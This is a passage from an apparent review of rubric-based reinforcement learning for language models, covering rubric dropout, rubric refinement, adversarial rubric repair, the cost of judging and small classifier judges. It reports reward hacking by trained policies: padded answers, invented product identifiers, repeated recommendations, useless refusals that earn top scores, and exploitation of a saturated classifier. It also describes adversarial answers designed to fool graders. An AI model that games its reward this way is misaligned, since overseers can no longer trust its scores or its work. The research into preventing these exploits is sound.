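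Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each training configuration only once, because a single 7B run occupied 16 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half. Their error bars account for the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. The difference between the weak and strong judges is unlikely to be luck, since it appeared in both subjects. Finer details, such as the exact step at which a policy peaked, could easily change in a second run. The reversal in medicine is better supported, because Ryu and colleagues reproduced it and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found it on average over three runs.

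The evidence from a shopping assistant in *QUBRIC* depends less on a judge's taste. Compared with training on program-checked rewards alone, training with prompt-specific rubrics raised the assistant's average helpfulness score from 54.8 to 69.7. It also raised the rate of made-up product identifiers from 11.3% to 29.5% and the rate of duplicate recommendations from 2.8% to 13.2%. The policy met the content criteria partly by repeating products and inventing others.

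## Changing the rubric to make it harder to exploit

A stronger judge applies a rubric more accurately, but it costs more per rollout and still can't penalise faults that the rubric leaves out. Several teams have instead kept a cheap judge and changed the rubric or how the training code uses it.

### Scoring a different part of the rubric at each step

Most rubric-based training keeps each prompt's rubric the same throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that this makes every criterion a stable target. Their example is "well-organized", a criterion that appears in many rubrics. If a policy learns that a tidy bulleted summary satisfies this criterion whatever the content, such summaries earn the same reward at every later step, on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion.

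At each step, the method removes a new random selection of each rubric's criteria, usually 30–50%, before computing the reward. It always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls. It is named after dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

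The training code has to use the same subset of criteria for every rollout of a prompt. Suppose two rollouts for the warfarin question are identical: both advise against ibuprofen, explain the bleeding risk and meet no other criteria. If the code drops "suggests an alternative" for the first rollout, that rollout scores 5 of the remaining 8 points, or 0.63. If it drops "explains the bleeding risk" for the second, that rollout scores 3 of 8, or 0.38. GRPO would then reinforce one rollout and discourage the other, whereas a shared subset would give both the same score.

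Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. For example, one rubric in the training data concerns the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires the answer to note that the injury is less common after age 5 and very rare after 7, and another requires the same facts under the heading "Upper Age Limit". If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, at least one of the two remains 75% of the time and still rewards the same content.

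*Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the two duplicates disappear together half the time. With dropout probability f, r duplicates all disappear with probability f if they share a block, but f^r if they drop out independently. The grouping can miss duplicates. In the same rubric, it puts two criteria in different blocks even though both require a peak age of 2 to 3 years.

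### A slower decline from the same peak

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on prompts from other sources. They used HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, for medicine and ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, for science. Both GPT-4o mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o mini.

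Without dropout, the 8B medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with preference models. In science, the reference score fell more steeply than in medicine, from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the maximum length.

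The table gives the 8B policies' reference scores. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Over-crediting also declined. In the late science tests, GPT-4o mini accepted and Claude rejected 37.3% of all criteria when the policy had trained without dropout, and 29.5% when half the criteria had been dropped. The medical policy improved most at considering the patient's context, where Claude's pass rate rose from 31.3% to 44.0% at step 600. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a late medical score of 27.7%, slightly worse than no dropout. Block dropout added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science at 8B.

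The medical gains are uncertain because Yang and colleagues ran every configuration only once, except the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout. Its two runs had late scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the 4B policy without dropout. The 3-point gain on HealthBench-Hard reported in the paper's abstract comes from the first run, and the second run showed no gain. The 3.1-point difference between these runs is also larger than the 8B policy's 2-point gain. The science result is more convincing because the 8B policy gained 7 points and both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes.

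Dropout barely changes the best score that a policy reaches, so a developer could get a higher score by stopping an ordinary run at its peak than by continuing to train with dropout. In medicine, the scores would be 31.2% and 30.1%, respectively. In science, they would be 67.5% and 57.4%. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science policy ended 16.4 points below its own peak.

To stop on time, however, developers need to know when scores have peaked, and they can't tell from the training reward. Yang and colleagues used an expensive reference judge, and Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalisation gap is a cheaper guide. Dropout reduces the harm from stopping late. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, dropout kept its advantage over the ordinary run. Dropout might be especially useful when one policy trains on many subjects whose scores peak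 at different times, although Yang and colleagues trained each policy on only one subject. Developers can also combine dropout with early stopping, which would have gained 2.3 points in science over early stopping alone, if the difference between single runs is real.

### Why dropout might work

On average, dropout favours the same answers as the full rubric. Call a rollout's *lead* on a criterion the criterion's weight times the difference between the rollout's verdict (1 or 0) and the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f,

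average total lead = (1 − f) × total lead on the full rubric

variance of the total lead = f(1 − f) × sum of the squared leads

Dropping each rubric criterion independently with probability f multiplies a rollout's average lead by 1 − f. GRPO's rescaling removes that factor, which leaves only the added noise. Suppose one rollout leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. At f = 0.5, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick aimed at one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer, and noisy rewards slow learning.

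Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism. One reason to doubt it is that their code draws a separate subset of criteria for each prompt. The explanation is meant to cover tricks like a bulleted summary that satisfies "well-organized" in hundreds of rubrics, but such a summary still earns its reward on about half of them at every step, and much of the noise should average out.

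Both judges in these tests graded the answers against rubrics, so they could detect over-crediting but not the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when judges compared answers without a rubric. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare dropout with a simple length penalty, which might have prevented some of the padding in science answers.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Dropout leaves the criteria as they are, so it can't help when an excellent answer and a merely good one both satisfy the whole rubric. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that such ties and errors near the top do the most damage. They start from the policy that would best balance reward against a KL penalty. It writes each answer with a probability proportional to

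starting probability × e^(reward ÷ size of the KL penalty)

The probability of an answer with a reward of 1, divided by the probability of an answer with a reward of 0, grows to 2.7 times its starting value with a penalty of 1, and to about 22,000 times with a penalty of 0.1.

Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four answers, whose true quality is 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0. The table shows the average true quality of the optimised policy's answers when the judge scores all four correctly and when it swaps two of the scores.

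| KL penalty | All scores correct | Two worst swapped | Two best swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.697 | 0.690 | 0.684 |
| 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.823 |

With the stronger penalty, confusing the two worst answers lowers performance about as much as confusing the two best. With the weaker one, the policy writes the top-scoring answer 88% of the time and almost never writes the two worst, so confusing those hardly matters, while confusing the two best lowers performance by 0.15. Zhang and colleagues extended the calculation to a continuous range of quality. They found that if a reward correctly ranked only the best 10% of answers, the policy's win rate still came close to the ideal after a moderate amount of optimisation.

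That calculation assumes the judge confuses bad answers only with other bad answers. But the policy that Liu and colleagues trained on a reasoning judge earned top scores for useless refusals. By the same formula, such an error is very harmful, because the exponent contains the judge's score rather than the true quality. A rubric therefore has to separate excellent answers from good ones and also keep bad answers from getting top scores. Zhang and colleagues designed their method mainly for the first task.

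### Sharper criteria from excellent answers

The starting model rarely writes excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. A preference model trained on such answers may learn to recognise the stronger models' style. A rubric is less likely to reward that style, because each criterion specifies the quality to be rewarded.

Their procedure scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and picks the two highest. GPT-4.1 compares them and turns their differences into new or revised criteria. This repeats with the revised rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required the answer to mention the need for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer did.

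Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics refined in different ways. They took good answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and great ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the most diverse pool, they collected 16 answers per prompt from several strong models. The results for medicine are below, with win rates measured against Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model of the same size.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
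|---|---|---|
| None (rubric written from the prompt) | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair of great answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs of great answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs of great, diverse answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

In finance, the win rate rose from 37.2% with the original rubrics to 49.6% with the most refined ones. In longer training runs, policies trained with the original rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and declined rapidly. The most refined rubrics delayed this decline until late in the run but did not prevent it.

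GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both, as Gao and colleagues had done with their gold model, so that the rubrics and the final judgments would apply the same standard for a good answer. The win rates may therefore overstate how much people would prefer the answers. Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, also rose.

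More accurate ranking of strong answers explains only part of the improvement. On pairs of answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as errors. Refining the rubrics with four pairs of great answers raised agreement to 49.2%, while refining them with the diverse pool, which produced the best medical policy, raised it to 47.9%. On pairs from the weaker starting model, the rubrics refined with the diverse pool had the highest agreement, at 69.8%.

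The new criteria may also worsen the imbalance towards presence-based criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The most common refinement in medicine, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification. Penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6%, and comparing good answers produced them more often than comparing great ones. Great answers seldom contain the bad habits a policy learns during training.

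### Adding criteria as the policy changes

A rubric writer can find those habits by reading the policy's current answers. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) update each prompt's rubric during training. At every step, they pair eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in each pair and writes criteria for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover. Another model call then removes duplicates. This adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric.

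One example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives nine points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, and another adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Both get full marks, but comparing them could produce a criterion that separates them.

Rezaei and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from missing criteria. Under their assumptions, the difference between the actual training update and the one a complete rubric would give is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion lowers this limit only if the criterion describes something people want, and o3-mini has to judge whether it does.

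Qwen2.5-7B was trained with several kinds of rubric and tested on AlpacaEval. The last column gives the win rate adjusted for answer length.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
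| Human-written, plus comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written, plus comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Adding new criteria from comparisons raised the ordinary win rate by up to 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone. The length-adjusted gain was only 2.4 to 3.5 points, so longer answers probably account for much of the ordinary gain. The fixed requirements, which Rezaei and colleagues took from Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists, did almost as well on the length-adjusted win rate and needed no extra comparisons. A separate policy trained on expert science and maths prompts improved slightly, from 36.2% to 38.1%, on GPQA-Diamond, where a judge's preference for longer answers can't affect the score.

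The comparisons add nine model calls per prompt at every step, plus the control model's answers. The judge also grades about eight more criteria per rollout, on top of an average of 10 for general prompts and 18 for expert ones.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2025) applies changing rubrics to *deep research*, in which a model searches for sources and writes a long answer with citations. A rubric written from memory may miss relevant facts, so Shao and colleagues first search the web with each question and have a model write an initial rubric from the results. Its criteria remain in use throughout training.

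At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a prompt, including what their searches found, and writes two kinds of new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful facts or strengths that the rubric doesn't yet cover, so a discovery in one rollout can become a requirement for later ones. Negative criteria penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look more precise. GPT-4.1 mini grades the answers.

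To stop the rubrics from growing without limit, the training code removes any added criterion on which all the rollouts score the same. It ranks the others by how much scores vary across rollouts and keeps only the highest-ranked ones. This limits the computation needed for judging, but it could also remove a useful prohibition. If every rollout stops copying, they all score the same on the criterion against copying, so the code removes it. Copying might then return until GPT-4.1 detects it again.

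Focusing on the criteria that vary most may also concentrate training on those that the policy is learning to exploit. Yang and colleagues suspect this happened when they tested a simplified version of POW3R, a method that gives such criteria more weight. Its medical score late in training was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary run. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the result may not apply to Shao and colleagues' method, which, unlike POW3R, also keeps adding new criteria.

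The resulting 8B model, DR Tulu, averaged 65.6 on four long-answer benchmarks, compared with 53.9 before reinforcement learning and 64.9 for OpenAI's deep research system. The 11.7-point gain reflects all of the reinforcement learning, including separate rewards for searching and citing, so it can't be credited to the evolving rubrics alone. The final training run took 27,000 GPU-hours, about 200 times as many as the imitation stage before it.

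### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for exploits before the policy can use them. In their method, RubricArmor, one model attacks the rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. For the warfarin rubric, the attacker might advise against ibuprofen, explain the bleeding risk, suggest an alternative, list the warning signs and then tell the father to stop taking his warfarin. This answer scores 1.0 and could put him in danger.

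A grader first confirms that the answer gets full marks. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, then checks that the fault is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric, for example by adding "does not advise stopping warfarin without medical advice". The system accepts the revision only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the revision keeps the valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

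Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs with a known better answer. Rubrics written directly from the prompt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for rubrics made with Zhang and colleagues' method and 77.1% for RubricArmor's. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, with the average number of criteria on JudgeBench rising from 4.36 to 4.66.

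They then trained three small Qwen policies on 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor produced the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. It gave the 7B policy a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 33.6%, compared with 31.9% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 28.9% before training. The policies also improved on HealthBench-Hard, although none of their training requests came from it.

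These tests give clearer evidence that the rubrics improved than that they resist exploitation. Training made three passes through 2,000 requests in batches of 128, which is only about 47 steps. Exploitation may take longer than that to develop, since the reference score in Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout didn't peak until about step 240. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect.

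Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also served as the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault that it doesn't recognise could go unnoticed in all four roles. The repairs take many model calls for each prompt, but a developer pays for them only once, before training, and the repairs stop early for more than half of the prompts.

### Letting code check the criteria that it can

Clearer rubric wording doesn't help if the judge credits an answer for something the answer never stated. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's role in scoring. Its tasks involve questions about images, many of which have an exact answer but also require reasoning that a program can't check.

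When a criterion has an exact target, such as a time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the stated value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the target. The extractor isn't given the target, because it might copy it when the policy's answer is wrong or missing. A language model grades the remaining criteria using a written reference. Neither model receives the image, because either could use it to work out the answer. If the policy fails an essential criterion, its reward is zero, so extra details can't compensate.

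To test this system, Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty answers, including some designed to fool the grader. The table shows how often the system wrongly gave them credit.

| Version | Answer omits its conclusion | Answer designed to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the targets visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in all three versions, so testing only on those answers would not have revealed the difference. The program doesn't remove the weakness entirely, because a deceptive answer can still mislead the extractor. In the full system, the deceptive answers fooled the grader more often on the criteria with exact targets (21.4%) than on the others (13.7%).

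Yu and colleagues compared their rewards with RLVR by training a 30B vision-language model on each of three datasets. The model's average score on 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training. RLVR raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the dataset, and their method raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. These gains may not carry over to advice or creative writing, where fewer criteria have exact targets. For example, a program could check the recommended dose in Gunjal and colleagues' bicarbonate question, but not whether a worried relative would understand the explanation.

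### Matching the method to the fault

The methods address different faults, all of which could occur in the same warfarin rubric.

| Fault | Example | Method | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | A stock list of warning signs earns the same points at every step | Rubric Dropout | At every step |
| Weak discrimination at the top | Two answers tie, though only one explains how to use the alternative safely | Chasing the Tail | Before training |
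| Staleness | The policy starts adding irrelevant treatments, which no criterion penalises | Online Rubrics Elicitation, DR Tulu | At every step |
| Defective wording or checking | An answer gets full marks and tells the father to stop taking warfarin | RubricArmor, Robust Rubric Rewards | Before training for RubricArmor, during grading for Robust Rubric Rewards |

These methods can't be ranked by their reported gains, because the experiments used different policies, judges and tests. Only RubricArmor and Zhang and colleagues' method have been compared directly, and only over short training runs. The methods' compute requirements are easier to compare. Dropout adds almost no computation, refining or attacking a rubric adds some for each prompt before training, and updating a rubric adds some for each prompt at every training step.

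A developer could combine several of these changes, such as by repairing the rubrics first and then training with dropout. But dropout removes criteria at random, including any that the developer or the repair step added to block a known exploit. If half the criteria drop out, a rule against advising the father to stop his warfarin would be absent about half the time, and an answer that broke the rule would lose no reward at those steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always apply, but they haven't tested this.

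## What judging costs during training, and a small judge that reduced it

Most of the repairs above keep a cheap judge because every training step produces a new batch of answers to score. Suppose each step uses 96 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The judge then makes 1,536 calls per step if it grades each answer on the whole rubric at once, or 11,520 if it grades each criterion separately and rubrics average 7.5 criteria, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Even with whole-rubric grading, a 600-step run needs 921,600 calls.

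Commercial providers charge for each token a model reads or writes, and written tokens cost several times as much as read ones. If each call reads 1,500 tokens of instructions, question, answer and rubric and writes 300, the run reads about 1.4 billion tokens and writes about 280 million. The table shows what the run would cost at four prices. The prices for GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 come from Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout*, and the other two come from *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to judge models that operate computers.

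| Judge | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted open model, about 9B | $0.04 | $0.20 | $110 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $370 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | $900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $8,300 |

A large company could easily afford $8,300 for one run, but a researcher comparing six training methods, with three runs of each to account for random variation, would pay about $150,000. This may be one reason why so many experiments in this field are single runs with small judges.

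### What sets the bill

Policies trained on rubrics tend to write longer answers, which cost more to judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, the average answer grew by about 3,700 characters. At roughly four characters a token, that adds more than 900 tokens to every judge call, so judging each step costs more as training continues.

Grading each criterion in a separate call repeats the question and the answer every time. If each call reads 1,200 tokens and writes 40, the GPT-4o mini bill rises from $370 to about $1,400, almost all of it for rereading the same text. Developers who run their own judge can avoid much of this cost, because the server can store its work on the opening part of a prompt and reuse it when the next call starts the same way. Wan and colleagues count such repeated text as free in their cost estimates, and their server logs support this.

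A judge that reasons before giving its verdict costs more mainly because it writes more output tokens, which are priced higher than input tokens. If it writes 1,000 tokens per call instead of 300, the Claude bill rises from $8,300 to about $18,000. Taking five votes on each answer multiplies the output tokens by five, and the input tokens too unless the server reuses the processed prompt.

If a judge compares every pair of answers, a group of m rollouts needs m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so 16 rollouts need 120 and 32 need 496. With 96 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, each training step needs 11,520 comparisons, as many calls as grading every rollout on 7.5 criteria separately. Checking both orders doubles the number. Small groups need few extra calls, since four rollouts need six comparisons instead of four grades. Rubric-ARM compares every rollout with the same single answer, so 16 rollouts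 need only 32 calls, even with both orders.

### Price, GPU-hours and waiting time

Developers who run their own judge pay for hardware instead of tokens, so they measure the cost in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they are in use. Adding GPUs for the judge can make the run finish sooner while raising its cost.

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for training with and without a judge. The policy answers factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, often over several rounds. A program checks the final answer, and this check alone sets the reward. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, decides whether each search round found new and relevant evidence and whether the policy's reasoning was sound. When the final answer is right, the training code gives credit only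 to the answer itself and to the search rounds that passed both of the judge's tests.

Without the judge, training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. With it, training took 11.7 hours on five. The wait grew by 33%, which is the increase that the paper reports, but the GPU-hours grew from 35.2 to 58.5, or 66%. The judge's own GPU accounts for 11.7 of the extra 23.3 GPU-hours. The other four GPUs account for the remaining 11.6, because each was in use for 2.9 hours longer. Half of the judge's cost therefore fell on hardware that wasn't running it. (In Liu and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges, the judge's GPUs used half of all the GPU-hours.)

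In return, an 8B policy's accuracy on a set of hard questions rose from 29.9% to 31.4%. This use of a judge is also relatively safe, because the judge can't cause a wrong answer to be rewarded. At worst, it gives credit to useless searches that precede a right answer. Wang, Xi and colleagues checked the judge against a person on 97 search rounds, and the two agreed on 93. Those rounds came from a policy trained without the judge, so the check doesn't cover behavior a policy might learn from the judge's credit. However, accuracy improved steadily over the 200 training steps.

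### Reading the verdict before the judge writes it

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at New York University and Yale tried to make the judge much cheaper to run. They suspected that a small model may represent whether an answer meets a criterion even if it can't reliably write the correct verdict.

They give Qwen3-1.7B a prompt containing the question, the answer and one criterion. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*. They take the last token's hidden state from one layer and pass it to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer meets the criterion. The language model's weights stay fixed, and it generates no text.

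The reward uses Gunjal and colleagues' explicit scoring, with these probabilities in place of yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose two warfarin answers both advise against ibuprofen, but one does so more clearly. A yes-or-no judge would give both full marks for that criterion, while the classifier might give them 0.95 and 0.7, which lets GRPO rank them.

To train the classifier, the researchers paid about $2.43 to have GPT-4o mark 500 answers on a total of 3,766 criteria. They used 450 of the answers to fit the weights and 50 to choose the layer. At that price, half a cent an answer, having GPT-4o mark all 25,600 rollouts of the later training run would have cost about $125. The classifier therefore saved little money in this case, but for the 921,600 rollouts of the example above, GPT-4o would cost about $4,500. A new subject may also require new labels. A classifier trained on science rubrics reached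 a macro-F1 of 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical rubrics.

On fixed answers, the classifier was far more accurate than the same model's written verdicts. Xie and colleagues compared the two on 4,518 decisions from science rubrics, treating GPT-4o's marks as correct.

| Qwen3-1.7B | Macro-F1 | Wrongly ticks | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written verdict | 0.443 | 33.7% | 4.2% |
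| Classifier | 0.835 | 6.7% | 9.0% |

Training the model to write better verdicts raised its score from 0.443 to only 0.708. The classifier came close to the much larger GPT-5, which agreed with GPT-4o's marks on a sample of 99 answers with a macro-F1 of 0.853.

One question in the data asks which process releases energy in stars. The answer was "Conversion of hydrogen into helium via nuclear fusion", but one criterion also required it to explain that fusion turns mass into energy. The written verdict accepted the answer, although it only matched the topic and lacked that explanation, while the classifier rejected it. The classifier also makes mistakes, such as marking down a quantum mechanics answer for omitting the form of a wavefunction that the answer plainly gave.

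The classifier's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. The 1,000 questions used to train this version came with reference answers and answers from Qwen3-4B. Adding answers from two other models, Mistral and OLMo 2, to the test set lowered the macro-F1 from 0.835 to 0.741. A policy's writing also changes during reinforcement learning, so the classifier may become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those in its training data.

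### A tenfold saving in a run that finished a fifth sooner

The researchers then used the classifier as the reward for training Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 science questions with GRPO. In a second run, they changed only the reward, using Qwen3-8B as a generative judge that wrote a verdict on each criterion. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded both policies' answers to 100 other questions.

| | 1.7B classifier | 8B generative judge |
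|---|---|---|
| Judge time per criterion | 0.08 seconds | 1.28 seconds |
| Total judge time | 2.33 hours | 24.98 hours |
| Length of the whole run | 8.9 hours | 11.2 hours |
| Policy's score (0.232 before training) | 0.643 | 0.594 |

The generative judge used 10.7 times as much judge time, but its run took only 1.26 times as long. Judge time is the total across calls that run in parallel, so almost 25 hours of judging fit into an 11-hour run. Generating rollouts and updating the policy's weights also take time, which a faster judge would not reduce.

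The classifier's higher policy score is less certain than its speed. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.523 to 0.662, overlap considerably, and Xie and colleagues ran each configuration only once. GPT-4o also supplied both the classifier's training labels and the final grades, which favours a judge trained to imitate it. The generative judge had no such training and was prompted to give only a verdict. Its macro-F1 on the fixed science answers was only 0.609. The result is good evidence that a fast classifier can replace a mediocre 8B judge with little or no loss, but it doesn't show that the classifier could replace a judge that reasons well.

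### Why larger classifiers trained worse policies

Xie and colleagues also trained policies using classifiers built on Qwen3 models of other sizes. Larger classifiers were more accurate, but beyond 1.7B parameters they produced worse policies.

| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B classifier | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B classifier | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B classifier | 0.851 | 0.588 |
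| 8B classifier | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The agreement figures come from classifiers that learned from more labels than the classifiers used to train the policies. This probably matters little, since the 1.7B classifier's agreement fell by only 0.016 when it learned from a quarter of the training questions. Training with the most accurate judge produced one of the worst policies, as in Raychev and colleagues' experiments with creative writing.

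The researchers suggest *saturation* as a possible explanation, in which the judge gives nearly every answer the maximum score. They looked at eight groups of four rollouts per judge from step 800.

| Judge | Average reward | Average standard deviation within a group | Groups with all rewards above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B classifier | 0.911 | 0.032 | 12.5% |
| 8B classifier | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 100% |
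| 8B generative judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 12.5% |

Xie and colleagues say that such uniform rewards give GRPO little basis for ranking the answers. But the effect is probably worse than a lack of information, because GRPO rescales rewards so that differences of 0.0005 count as much as differences of 0.1, and the smaller differences may be mostly noise.

The averages also suggest that the policy had learned to exploit the 8B classifier. The classifier gave the policy's rollouts almost perfect scores, while GPT-4o gave the same policy 0.506 on the test questions. One of the policy's answers repeated the label that introduces an assistant's reply, and GPT-4o scored that answer zero. The 1.7B classifier also overrated its policy, with an average of 0.911 against GPT-4o's 0.643. For the generative judge, the figures were 0.706 and 0.594, a much smaller gap. These comparisons are rough, because the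 rewards and the grades come from different questions and each average covers only 32 rollouts, but they give no reason to think that the classifier is harder to exploit than the judge it replaced.

Saturation can't yet explain the whole pattern. The policy trained with the 4B classifier also did worse than the one trained with the 1.7B classifier, but the paper gives no reward figures for the 4B classifier, so we can't tell whether its reward saturated. Each judge was used in one run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

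### What the human audit tested

Members of the research team compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained model's on 100 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained policy's answer on 72 questions and the untrained model's on 6, called 13 ties and were unsure about 9. GPT-4o's scores favoured the trained policy on 80 and the untrained model on 9. On the 72 questions where the team members and GPT-4o's scores each favoured one answer, they favoured the same one 69 times.

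This is better evidence than most of the rubric experiments offer, since people rarely read the answers. But Qwen3-4B-Base is easy to beat because it has had no training as an assistant. The audit also did not compare the classifier's policy with the generative judge's, as it would need to do to test the claim about cost. The people saw the reference answer and the titles of the rubric's criteria, so they were looking for much the same content as the judge. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

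The policy also improved somewhat on GPQA-Diamond, a test that uses no judge. Its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, or about ten more correct answers out of 198 questions.

These results don't show how well the classifier would work in longer training. Xie and colleagues compared the policies only at step 800, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's scores were still rising or had begun to fall. Mahmoud and colleagues' cheap judge also trained a better policy for 200 steps, but the policy's HealthBench score then declined. Xie and colleagues describe their checks against overoptimisation as evidence for this one setting.

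### Keeping the reasoning but shortening it

A classifier saves time by skipping the written reasoning. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes LatentGRM, a judge that compares two answers using a rubric. It keeps the intermediate steps but compresses them. An ordinary reasoning judge picks one token at each step and feeds it back as input for the next. LatentGRM instead feeds back a weighted blend of several likely tokens, and one blend can represent about eight tokens of written evaluation.

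In the first stage of training, one model compresses written evaluations into a series of blends, and another learns to recover the rest of the evaluation and the verdict from them. In the second stage, the judge learns to produce the blends itself from the question, the rubric and the two answers. The compression splits each evaluation at natural boundaries, such as the end of a criterion or sentence. With five votes, this raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.8 points compared with splitting every eight tokens.

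The 8B version's evaluations were about one-ninth as long as those of a judge trained on the same data to write out its evaluations in full. With five votes on each pair, its total judging time was 6.1 to 7.0 times lower. It averaged 69.0% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 68.1% for the other judge.

Those accuracy figures were measured on fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show what a policy would learn by training against LatentGRM for hundreds of steps. Compression could also make exploits harder to investigate, because LatentGRM doesn't write explanations like the ones Mahmoud and colleagues read to classify their weak judge's errors. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the saved blends back into text, which would help, but the reconstructed text may not match what decided the verdict.

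### Comparing with anchors

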